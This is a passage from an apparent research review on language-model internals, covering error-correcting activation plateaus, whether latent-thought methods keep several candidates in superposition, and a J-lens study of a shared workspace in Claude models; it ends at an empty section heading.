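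The two learned codes handle interference differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network makes small errors all the time, while Gibson's is nearly exact on most inputs and makes an obvious mistake on a few. Gibson's analysis explains why a complete match beats an incomplete one, but not why the correct tokens get such equal probabilities. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Gibson's result does show that one narrow vector can support several equally likely next tokens, as a mixed prompt requires.

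### Memorising more names than neurons

A network can memorise more facts than it has neurons without using a shared code. One example is a network with six neurons that had to recognise the names of eight famous athletes and reject mismatched names such as "Peyton Ruth".

A shared code can solve this task. In one such code, each neuron responds to the first and last names of four of the athletes, and each athlete's name activates a different set of three neurons. "Babe Ruth" activates all three of its neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only the two that "Peyton Manning" and "Babe Ruth" have in common. The network accepts a name if three neurons are active.

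The trained network used this method in only a couple of its neurons. Others worked in pairs and rejected incorrect names by subtraction. For example, if "Babe" counts as +1, "Ruth" as −1, "Peyton" as +2 and "Manning" as −2, then each correct full name adds up to zero and "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron detects positive totals and the other negative ones. If no two people share a first or last name, these two neurons can handle any number of people.

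The subtraction method computes only one function, whether a name is correct, and discards the person's identity. The shared code keeps the identity, which later layers would need to look up anything else about the person. So before concluding that a small network computes many functions with few neurons, we need to check that its task cannot be reduced to a single simpler function.

### Signs of error correction in language models

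Nobody can read codewords off a language model's weights in this way, because its features are unknown. Researchers can instead test indirectly, by looking for error correction. The theory predicts that a model computing with shared neurons over many layers must suppress interference while letting real features through. It should therefore respond more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several features' directions.

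Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this pattern using activation plateaus. Earlier work had shown that small changes to a language model's activations in an early layer often have almost no effect on later layers. This range of small changes is the plateau, and beyond it the effect rises steeply.

They changed the residual stream after an early layer, usually layer 2, by rotating it. If $a$ is the original activation and $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to it, the new activation is

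$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\; \|a\|\, u$$

This turns $a$ through an angle $\alpha$ towards $u$ without changing its length, so any effect comes from the change in direction alone. They increased $\alpha$ until the activation in the second-to-last layer had moved by more than a set amount, and called the angle at that point the plateau-breaking angle. Each measurement used the median response over 30 short prompts.

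For two directions, let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles along each one alone. The researchers then rotated the activation towards mixtures of the two, $\cos\varphi\,u_1 + \sin\varphi\,u_2$, and found the angle $\alpha$ that broke the plateau for each mixture. They fitted the results with the equation of a superellipse:

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

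With $p = 2$ the curve is a circle, and a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after allowing for their different sensitivities. As $p$ grows, mixtures need a larger push because the curve approaches a square, where only the larger of the two components matters.

The threshold is $p = 2$ because the response there depends on a quadratic form, which can have no more independent sensitive directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Superposition requires more sensitive directions than that, which is possible when $p$ is above 2.

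### What the exponent showed

The researchers had no list of true features, so they used three kinds of candidates. The first kind, contrastive directions, are differences between average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for concepts such as gender and wealth, for natural languages and for programming languages. The other two kinds came from a sparse autoencoder and MELBO, a method that searches for the directions with the largest effect on later layers.

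The three controls were random directions, the directions along which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and average differences between unrelated prompts. The last control has the same statistical background as the contrastive directions but no shared meaning.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
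| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median $p$ for contrastive directions was 2.30. These directions gave values above 2 in all six models the researchers tested, which came from different developers and had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The values stayed above 2 when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold or the measure of the response. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily to 2.

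An exponent of 2.3 is a small effect for two directions. If both are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be larger than a change along one direction by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

which is 1.05 for $p = 2.3$. But interference usually comes from many features at once. If the same rule applied to a change spread evenly over 100 features, the change would have to be 35% larger to break the plateau. The experiments tested only pairs, so this figure is an extrapolation.

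The true exponent could be higher, because the candidates probably match the model's features only roughly. The researchers checked this in an artificial network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions, which are known in this network, gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the language models' exponents. This supports the method, but the network had only two layers, an unusual activation function and mostly random weights.

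### From error correction to shared neurons

The results are good evidence that language models respond differently to some meaningful directions than to mixtures of them. They are weaker evidence that the models compute with shared neurons. A network in which every function had its own neurons might also learn to ignore small disturbances, because its inputs are noisy. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus could reflect general robustness. They also suggest that natural activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the model may move disturbed activations back onto it. Such a correction would not need fixed feature directions.

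The small number of directions is another limitation. The argument about $p = 2$ matters when a model favours more directions than it has dimensions, but 33 directions would easily fit at right angles to one another in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The experiment shows that some directions are special, but it doesn't show that there are too many for each to have its own dimension.

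In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponent $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

Later work gives evidence for a broader form of error correction. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around a circle and measured how far each small step shifted the output of the next few layers. The layers draw neighbouring activations together where the shift is small, forming a basin, and push them apart where it is large, forming a barrier.

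Two activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, while artificial activations with the same average and correlations between entries generally shared one basin. The model treated artificial activations more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which suggests that the correction is spread over many layers.

Some basins correspond to recognisable features. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins, with English occupying the largest. The researchers used this to improve steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. To switch the model from English to Chinese, they chose the vector's strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, the model's top choice was Chinese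 for 77.9% of tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is modest, but it shows that the basins help predict an intervention's effect.

Basins could also make it harder to run several tasks at once, because a correction that pulls every activation into the nearest basin would tend to turn a blend of two states into one or the other. Yet Llama-3 8B assigned probability to both answers when given a blend of the vectors for translating into German and Italian. The correction may be too weak to erase such blends, or the two tasks may lie in the same basin. Finlayson and colleagues did not test activations that carried two tasks.

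## Whether models keep several candidate thoughts alive

A model that gives probability to several answers still has to write one token at a time, and writing a token usually eliminates the other answers. To try to avoid this, some models take a vector, called a latent thought, as their next input instead of a written token. If one latent thought could represent several candidate tokens, the model could develop several lines of reasoning in each forward pass and choose among them at the end.

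Soft Thinking produces latent thoughts without any extra training. The model computes its next-token distribution as usual but doesn't choose a token. Its next input is the average of the token embeddings $e_k$ (the vectors from the model's lookup table), weighted by their probabilities $p_k$:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

A model that assigns 60% probability to "add" and 40% to "multiply" would therefore receive a vector that is 60% "add" and 40% "multiply".

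Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought, feeds the last layer's hidden state straight back as the next input instead of converting it to a token. Pretraining doesn't include such inputs, so models need further training to use them. The usual method starts with written reasoning and replaces its steps, one after another, with these hidden states, called latent thoughts, until only the answer is in words.

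### How one vector could search a graph

The best theoretical argument for latent thoughts concerns finding a route through a graph. Suppose the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G connect seven places, and a model has to work out which of E and G it can reach from A. A model that writes its reasoning has to choose between B and C. If it chooses B, it gets to D, a dead end, and has to go back.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, designed a two-layer transformer that follows both branches together. Each latent thought is the sum of the embeddings of all places reached so far, scaled to length 1:

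| Latent thoughts | Places in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |

After two thoughts, the dot product of the vector with E is 0.45 and with G it is 0, so the model answers E.

The first layer copies the start and end of each arrow onto one token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a place it contains and adds the places where those arrows end. The MLP then removes anything below a threshold and gives the remaining places equal weight, much as the error-correction layers described earlier remove noise.

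This takes at most about as many latent thoughts as the graph's diameter, which is the number of steps between the two places furthest apart. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its reasoning takes on the order of $n^2$ written steps for $n$ places, though nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many.

The construction avoids two difficulties that a language model would face. Its token embeddings are exactly orthogonal, so the places never interfere, but the vector needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. The vector also records only which places have been reached, so once it contains both D and E, it doesn't show that the route to E went through C. That is enough to determine what is reachable, but in a calculation where each line of reasoning has its own intermediate results, the model would also have to solve the binding problem.

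Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA, a set of two-choice logic puzzles based on such graphs. It solved nearly all of them with latent thoughts, compared with about 75% with written reasoning. A 12-layer network using written reasoning solved 83%. At the first latent thought, the average attention score was 2.12 for arrows from reachable places and 0.04 for other arrows. The search had narrowed by the fourth thought, when the score was 2.23 for arrows on the correct path but only 0.29 for arrows from reachable places in general.

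The model learned to consider alternative paths even though it was trained only on correct ones. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces this behavior on the same kind of problem.

### What pretrained models do with a blended word

Large pretrained models behave very differently. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) ran Soft Thinking on 500 mathematics problems with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the model's token distribution at each layer, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and zero when it is all on one. If Soft Thinking kept several candidates alive, entropy in the middle layers should be higher than when the model reads ordinary tokens, but the entropy profiles were nearly identical in the two cases.

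The researchers also replaced individual soft tokens with their most probable word and ran the model again. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. Over nearly a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B, they compared the model's prediction from each soft token with its predictions from each of the two most probable words alone. The soft token's prediction was usually almost the same as the top word's and completely different from the second word's.

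This makes Soft Thinking resemble greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most probable token. At each step, the top token determines the next prediction. Across eight benchmarks, Soft Thinking lowered the average score of three 32-billion-parameter models by 2 to 6 points compared with ordinary random sampling. Adding random noise to the weights of each blend raised the scores slightly above those for sampling. But the noise can help simply by letting a different token dominate, so the improvement doesn't show that the model follows several tokens at once.

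### Was there a mixture to lose?

The obvious weakness of these results is that the soft tokens contained very little mixture. The average entropy of the mixing weights was 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 0.69 for an even blend of two words. If only two words are mixed, 0.18 nats corresponds to a blend of about 96% and 4%, and 0.10 to about 98% and 2%. Two vectors that start out this similar would probably remain similar in any network.

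So both groups also tested stronger blends. Wu and colleagues chose points where two words led to different predictions, and gave the first word a weight of 60% and the second 40%. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed tokens associated with both words. In later layers, it showed mostly tokens associated with the first word.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 words equal weights. In the middle layers, the representations still came close to those for the most probable word alone. However, the equal weights had some effect. With three words, QwQ-32B's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 94.0%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary Soft Thinking, and its answers were about a third longer.

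Another experiment by the same researchers is less convincing. They fed Pythia-1B an equally weighted blend of random words and found that the entropy of its predictions collapsed in the last layers, while in an untrained copy it stayed near the maximum. But an untrained network makes nearly uniform predictions even from a single word, so its high entropy doesn't show that it preserved the blend.

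The logit lens could also miss a second candidate that the model stores in a form unlike its output tokens. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, avoided the lens by comparing hidden states directly. If $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ are the states for two pure words, and $h(w)$ is the state for a blend with weight $w$ on the first, the recovered weight is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\big(h(w)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}$$

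If a network preserves the blend, $\alpha(w) = w$. Backour turned this into a score that is 1 if the network preserves the blend perfectly and 0 if it switches abruptly from one word to the other at 50%.

On 1,000 simple questions, such as whether a blend of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.33 in its last layer for preserving the blend. Untrained networks with the same design averaged 0.73, so training causes most of the loss of blends. Larger models preserved blends less well. The score fell from 0.63 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.13 for the largest (27 billion), and three Gemma 4 models showed the same trend.

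When asked the colour of a blend of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", a model that answered faithfully would give red a 50% probability. Averaged over several such blends and wordings, the model gave 99.5% to the colour with the largest share.

This is stronger evidence of collapse than the original Soft Thinking tests provided, because the blends were substantial and the measurement didn't depend on output tokens. The evidence is still incomplete, because $\alpha(w)$ measures only a state's position along the line between the two pure states. Traces of the weaker word could survive in other directions.

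Soft Thinking would have trouble even if the layers preserved every blend perfectly. As with blended task vectors, averaging two sets of logits and then applying softmax exaggerates differences, and Soft Thinking feeds the result back in at every step. Backour describes this with $u = 2w - 1$, which is 0 for an even blend and 1 or −1 for a pure word. When neither word has an overall advantage,

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

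where $L$ measures how strongly the two words disagree about what should come next. With $L = 4$, a 60/40 blend becomes 69/31, then 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3. When $L$ is below 2, every blend drifts towards 50/50, so the model can no longer tell 60/40 from 40/60. In the two models that Backour tested, $L$ was mostly above 2.

### Fine-tuned models that don't need their thoughts

Coconut avoids the softmax by feeding back the hidden state itself. But in pretrained models fine-tuned with it, the latent thoughts often have very little effect. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on ProsQA, and it chose the right answer 99.0% of the time with or without its latent thoughts. Removing them from three newer models lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from steering experiments, describing Coconut's latent thoughts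 as mainly placeholders.

Logit lens results suggest why GPT-2 didn't need the latent thoughts. The final answer was already the strongest candidate at the first one. By contrast, a model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next step first and the final answer only at the end. GPT-2 had apparently found the answer while reading the question. It may have used superficial clues or searched the graph within that one pass, across its layers and token positions, but nobody has traced which. The result is evidence against parallel search in the latent thoughts, but the model may still search in parallel before them.

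Latent thoughts matter more for arithmetic than for ProsQA. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added overwhelming noise to the latent thoughts just before the answer. A GPT-2 Coconut model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 34% to 4%. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 37% to 21% on the same problems but stayed at 99.4% on ProsQA.

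They then looked for alternatives inside the thoughts the model was using. They trained an improved Coconut model that could switch from latent to written reasoning, let it take a few latent steps, and then sampled 100 written continuations. For comparison, they fixed the same number of written steps and sampled from there.

| Steps before sampling | Different next steps, latent | Different next steps, written | At least one correct answer in 100, latent | At least one correct answer in 100, written |
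|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 82% | 62% |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 76% | 48% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 69% | 44% |

The latent thoughts clearly left more possibilities open, and this evidence doesn't depend on the logit lens. But the number of possibilities should keep growing in a full parallel search, and here it fell after the second step. The most common answer among the 100 was no more accurate than with written steps, and after five steps it was slightly less accurate (39% against 44%). A thought that leaves much of the problem unsolved would also lead to varied continuations, so variety alone doesn't show that the model had worked on several solutions.

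### What changes when training starts from scratch

The clearest evidence that a model can keep several candidates in a latent thought comes from small networks trained with latent thoughts from the start. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained such networks on a simplified ProsQA. A two-layer network's latent thoughts favoured the correct next place but also gave substantial weight to its wrong neighbours. This was still true when the network had first learned to solve the puzzles with written reasoning, so learning to predict written tokens doesn't always prevent a model from keeping alternatives.

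Without these thoughts, the two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Over three training runs, the average fell from 96.0% to 30.9%. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so a score of 13.8% suggests that the network often named neither candidate once its usual sequence of inputs was disrupted. Some of the drop therefore probably has little to do with search.

The three-run averages also show that deeper networks relied less on their latent thoughts. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy from 83% to 68% at 8 layers and from 72% to 54% at 12 layers. The single runs in the paper's main text had suggested that deep networks depended on them much more.

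Width seems to affect accuracy more than depth does. In two-layer networks, accuracy rose from 65% with 64 dimensions to 75% with 256, 92% with 384 and 97% with 768. Increasing the depth of the 64-dimensional network from 2 to 12 layers raised its accuracy only from 65% to 68%. The construction by Zhu and colleagues would need a little over 120 dimensions for this 40-token vocabulary, so the trained networks used their width less efficiently than the construction would.

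Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also made networks deeper and narrower while keeping the number of parameters constant, and accuracy fell from 96.0% at 2 layers to 72.4% at 12. But it fell slightly further, to 71.7%, when they added layers without reducing the width. The lower accuracy of the deep, narrow networks may therefore come from the difficulty of training deep networks rather than from their narrowness.

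### Methods that claim to preserve several paths

Several newer methods train pretrained models to use blends, and one paper reports direct signs of parallel reasoning. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) compress each segment of written reasoning into a weighted average of token embeddings and train the model to produce these averages itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, using about 760 reasoning steps on average. The same model trained on written reasoning scored 73.8% and used about 2,770 steps.

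To look for parallel paths, Deng and colleagues wrote several solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems and measured how much the latent thoughts supported each solution. The support was spread over the equivalent of three to four solutions. However, solutions to the same problem share many numbers and operations. In the published example, at least two solutions include the step 20 × 0.5 = 10, so a model that followed only one of them would seem to support both. The definition of separate computations also requires disturbing one path to see whether the others survive, which the researchers did not do.

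Better scores are even less direct evidence that a model keeps several candidates alive. In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) sample several candidate words at each step, merge their embeddings and train the model on the result with reinforcement learning. This method outperformed written reasoning on difficult mathematics problems and used shorter sequences, but a model could achieve this by making better use of the dominant word.

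Some papers also use "superposition" to mean combining consecutive tokens from one line of reasoning, which doesn't keep rival ideas alive. *SuperThoughts* (2026) packs two such tokens into a vector, which halves the number of passes. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) average consecutive tokens. They found that their method and an earlier one worked well when the reasoning was short, but when it averaged about 350 tokens, the better of the two had only about 40% of the accuracy of written reasoning.

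Training a model on several valid solutions may not be enough either. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, did not benefit from additional solutions.

### Why blended tasks can survive when blended words don't

The collapse of blended words is compatible with the earlier finding that Llama-3 8B gave probability to both translations when it received a blend of the German and Italian task vectors, because the two kinds of blend enter the network at different depths and represent different things.

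A soft token enters before the first layer, so every layer can push it towards one word. In Qwen3.5-4B, the preservation score fell from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way through and 0.33 at the end. The translation vectors worked best at layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3 8B. A blend inserted there skips more than half of the network, including the early layers that identify the words in the input.

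A token embedding represents the word at a position, and in ordinary text each position holds exactly one word, so a network loses nothing by settling on one quickly. A task vector influences which word should come next, and several words are often plausible. Training rewards a model for dividing its probability among them and penalises it heavily for ruling out the one that follows. This creates an incentive to carry uncertainty about the output through to the last layer, but no incentive to preserve an input that is half "blood" and half "grass".

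The small networks trained from scratch fit this explanation. Their training included blended inputs, and they had to represent several places at once to solve the puzzles.

The difference between words and tasks is also one of degree. Later layers of Qwen3.5-4B continued to distort blended words, and blended task vectors produced more errors and followed their weights less closely than real mixed prompts did. The word and task experiments blended different content, at different depths and in different models, so they don't show which difference matters most.

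## A small shared workspace beside automatic processing

A language model might handle some computations in a forward pass differently from others. Well-practised computations, such as continuing a text in Spanish, could run in parallel in their own circuits. Computations that combine information in new ways could exchange results through a workspace, a small set of representations that many parts of the network read from and write to. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which describes the brain as many specialised processors connected by a shared hub with limited capacity.

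Most of the evidence for a workspace in language models comes from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers first looked for representations that the model could readily put into words, then tested what else the model used them for.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Their main tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. More activity along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, either immediately or later. The method has four steps:

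1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's stream, both at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over all positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

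3. Multiply the average by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction for one token.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last steps. This gives a ranked list of tokens.

The averaging separates what a representation means from its use in one text. Suppose some activity represents a spider. It might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs, and "web" more likely in a story about a dusty attic. Over many texts such effects largely average out, leaving a greater chance of the word "spider".

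The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. On one question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions together can span the whole stream. The researchers therefore define the J-space by sparsity, so that it contains every activation that is a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space shares its neurons and dimensions with everything else. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, its contents look like a workspace from about 38 to 92. Before that range, the J-lens lists are mostly noise, and after it they show the next token.

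The lens also allows researchers to exchange one concept for another. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The strengths of the two concepts in an activation $h$ are $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two strengths. If they were 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", they become 0 and 3, and nothing outside the plane of the two directions changes.

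### Calculating while copying

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the J-lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". It showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the token the model had to write next.

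The hardest case to explain seems to be two computations sharing a single residual stream. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top of the list in that order, which suggests steps of a calculation rather than loose associations. Changing each number altered the answer only when done at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

The copying experiment does not fully meet the definition of simultaneous computation. The researchers did not report replacing "nine" to see whether "seven" would change while the sentence stayed the same, so nobody has shown that one can disturb the two computations separately. The model had also read the expression before it began to write, so attention could have brought the results forward from the prompt. In that case, the pass at "ook" retrieved nine and seven instead of calculating them.

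It is also unclear whether the calculation harmed the copying. In a related experiment, the model had to think, or avoid thinking, about one of 40 concepts while writing a sentence, and it copied the sentence perfectly in every trial. The researchers gave no such figure for the arithmetic trials. Copying eight words is also so easy that a model could assign lower probabilities to the correct tokens without making a mistake. A fall in those probabilities would be a more sensitive sign of interference than copying errors.

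The model doesn't seem to need an instruction to start the hidden task. When the prompt mentioned a concept or an expression, the target reached the top of the list on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling it not to think about the target made almost no difference. Calling the target irrelevant suppressed it more, but not completely.

A follow-up experiment gave the model two hidden tasks while it copied text. When the tasks involved two concepts, citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token. When one concept was among the top ten words, the other was too 46% of the time. The expected rate if the two appeared independently, calculated from prompts with one hidden task each, was 53%. When the tasks were citrus fruits and 3² − 2, the overlap was 9%, against an expected 29%. In the published example, fruit appeared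 at the token "ook" and the arithmetic answer at "on".

The model kept copying throughout, but its two hidden tasks, the fruit and the arithmetic, were usually prominent in different passes. Sharing affected the arithmetic more. Its answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when it was the only hidden task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about fruit. Some of the apparent exclusion could come from the measure, since number words can push fruit words out of the top ten without weakening them. But the two concepts hardly crowded each other out, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

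### Swapping what the workspace contains

If many circuits read the same representation, a single change to it should change all their results. The researchers tested this with prompts that asked for France's capital, language or continent. Replacing the representation of "France" with the one for "China" in the same way each time made the model give China's capital, language and continent.

The method was less reliable elsewhere. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, a swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength it worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept had been weak in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them inside it along directions the lens doesn't capture.

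Two other experiments compared tasks that need the same information. One used passages in Spanish and other languages, and the other used text with fixed-width lines.

| Swap | Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to French | Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Spanish to French | Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
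| Spanish to French | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spanish to French | Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |
| Forties to sixties | Give the line width in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Forties to sixties | Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Forties to sixties | Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right column | No change |

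The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. The same swap worked when the model had to name the language or the number, so its failure when the model was continuing the text wasn't due to weakness. The model must therefore use some other representation of the same fact to continue the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all four language tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that a task uses it. But no numbers appeared there during ordinary line wrapping.

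These results show that the tasks take different routes through the network. Each prompt gave the network only one task, so the results don't show the routes working at the same time.

Both routes can contribute to one answer. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate result 21 for 63 made Sonnet 4.5 favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping the next intermediate result, 42, for 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The model had also combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into the concept "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" again gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, which then receives the result.

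### Removing the workspace

To answer "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", a model must first identify the spider without writing the word. Swapping the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions. To test whether the effect was specific to the J-space, the researchers built representations of the intermediate answers without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the change from reaching the J-space.

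They then removed the workspace's contents more broadly. At each token, across a range of layers, they ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less, and the model's output remained fluent.

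In tests on a set of 14 tasks, the model was almost unaffected at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a given text. Its performance on translation, analogies, summaries, sonnets and recalling trivia without answer options fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

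Not all of this matches the intuitive division between automatic and deliberate work. Translation is highly practised in a language model, and a multiple-choice question can require some thought. The researchers suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. This is clear, but it makes the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. They also say they cannot predict which computations will use the workspace.

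### Room for one or two ideas at a time

About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at a given layer and position, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Several of the 25 active words can belong to the same idea. After the model read only "shark", its J-space also contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

To measure how many ideas the workspace can hold, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the workspace held only about six of those read so far at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was apparently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When the category changed, the old words disappeared almost immediately.

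Finding six ideas overall but only one or two per layer suggests that different layers can hold different ideas in the same pass. A model could therefore fit more into a small workspace by using its layers in turn.

Competition also appears when the input is ambiguous. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where the workspace begins, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. With the most ambiguous blends, the J-space had settled on one country by halfway through the network in most trials, while the rest of the activation often had not. This agrees with the collapse of blended words that Backour measured in other models. It also fits the idea that blended task vectors survive because they enter at a later layer,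 though nobody has checked whether Llama-3 8B has a similar boundary.

The network's weights are consistent with a widely shared format. The next MLP amplifies J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but it doesn't give a similar boost to the directions that individual neurons write along. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that copy J-space contents most strongly and faithfully between positions. Ablating them removed a third of the top 25 words from the J-space in the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for randomly chosen heads. However, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

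### Parallel routes and a shared bottleneck

These results suggest the hypothesis that practised computations run in parallel and pass information along their own routes. Flexible computations, whose results might go to any of many other circuits, have to use a common format and compete for the limited room in the workspace. This would explain why working out a sum, which needs the workspace, is easier while copying a sentence, which doesn't, than while thinking about fruit, which also does.

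A network might use such a bottleneck because it reduces the number of connections needed. If 100 circuits each produce a result that any of 100 others might need, connecting them directly would take 10,000 links. With a common format, each circuit needs only one link to the workspace, for a total of 200. The drawback is that unrelated results can interfere with each other, as graph models of multitasking predict for any shared representation.

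The hypothesis is compatible with several of the other mechanisms. The workspace consists of directions that overlap with the rest of the network's activity, so it still needs something like near-orthogonal channels to keep its contents readable. The hypothesis also leaves automatic processing largely unexplained. More than 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, and the researchers did not show that the processing there divides into separate modules or explain what keeps those computations from interfering with one another.

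### What the invited commentators made of it

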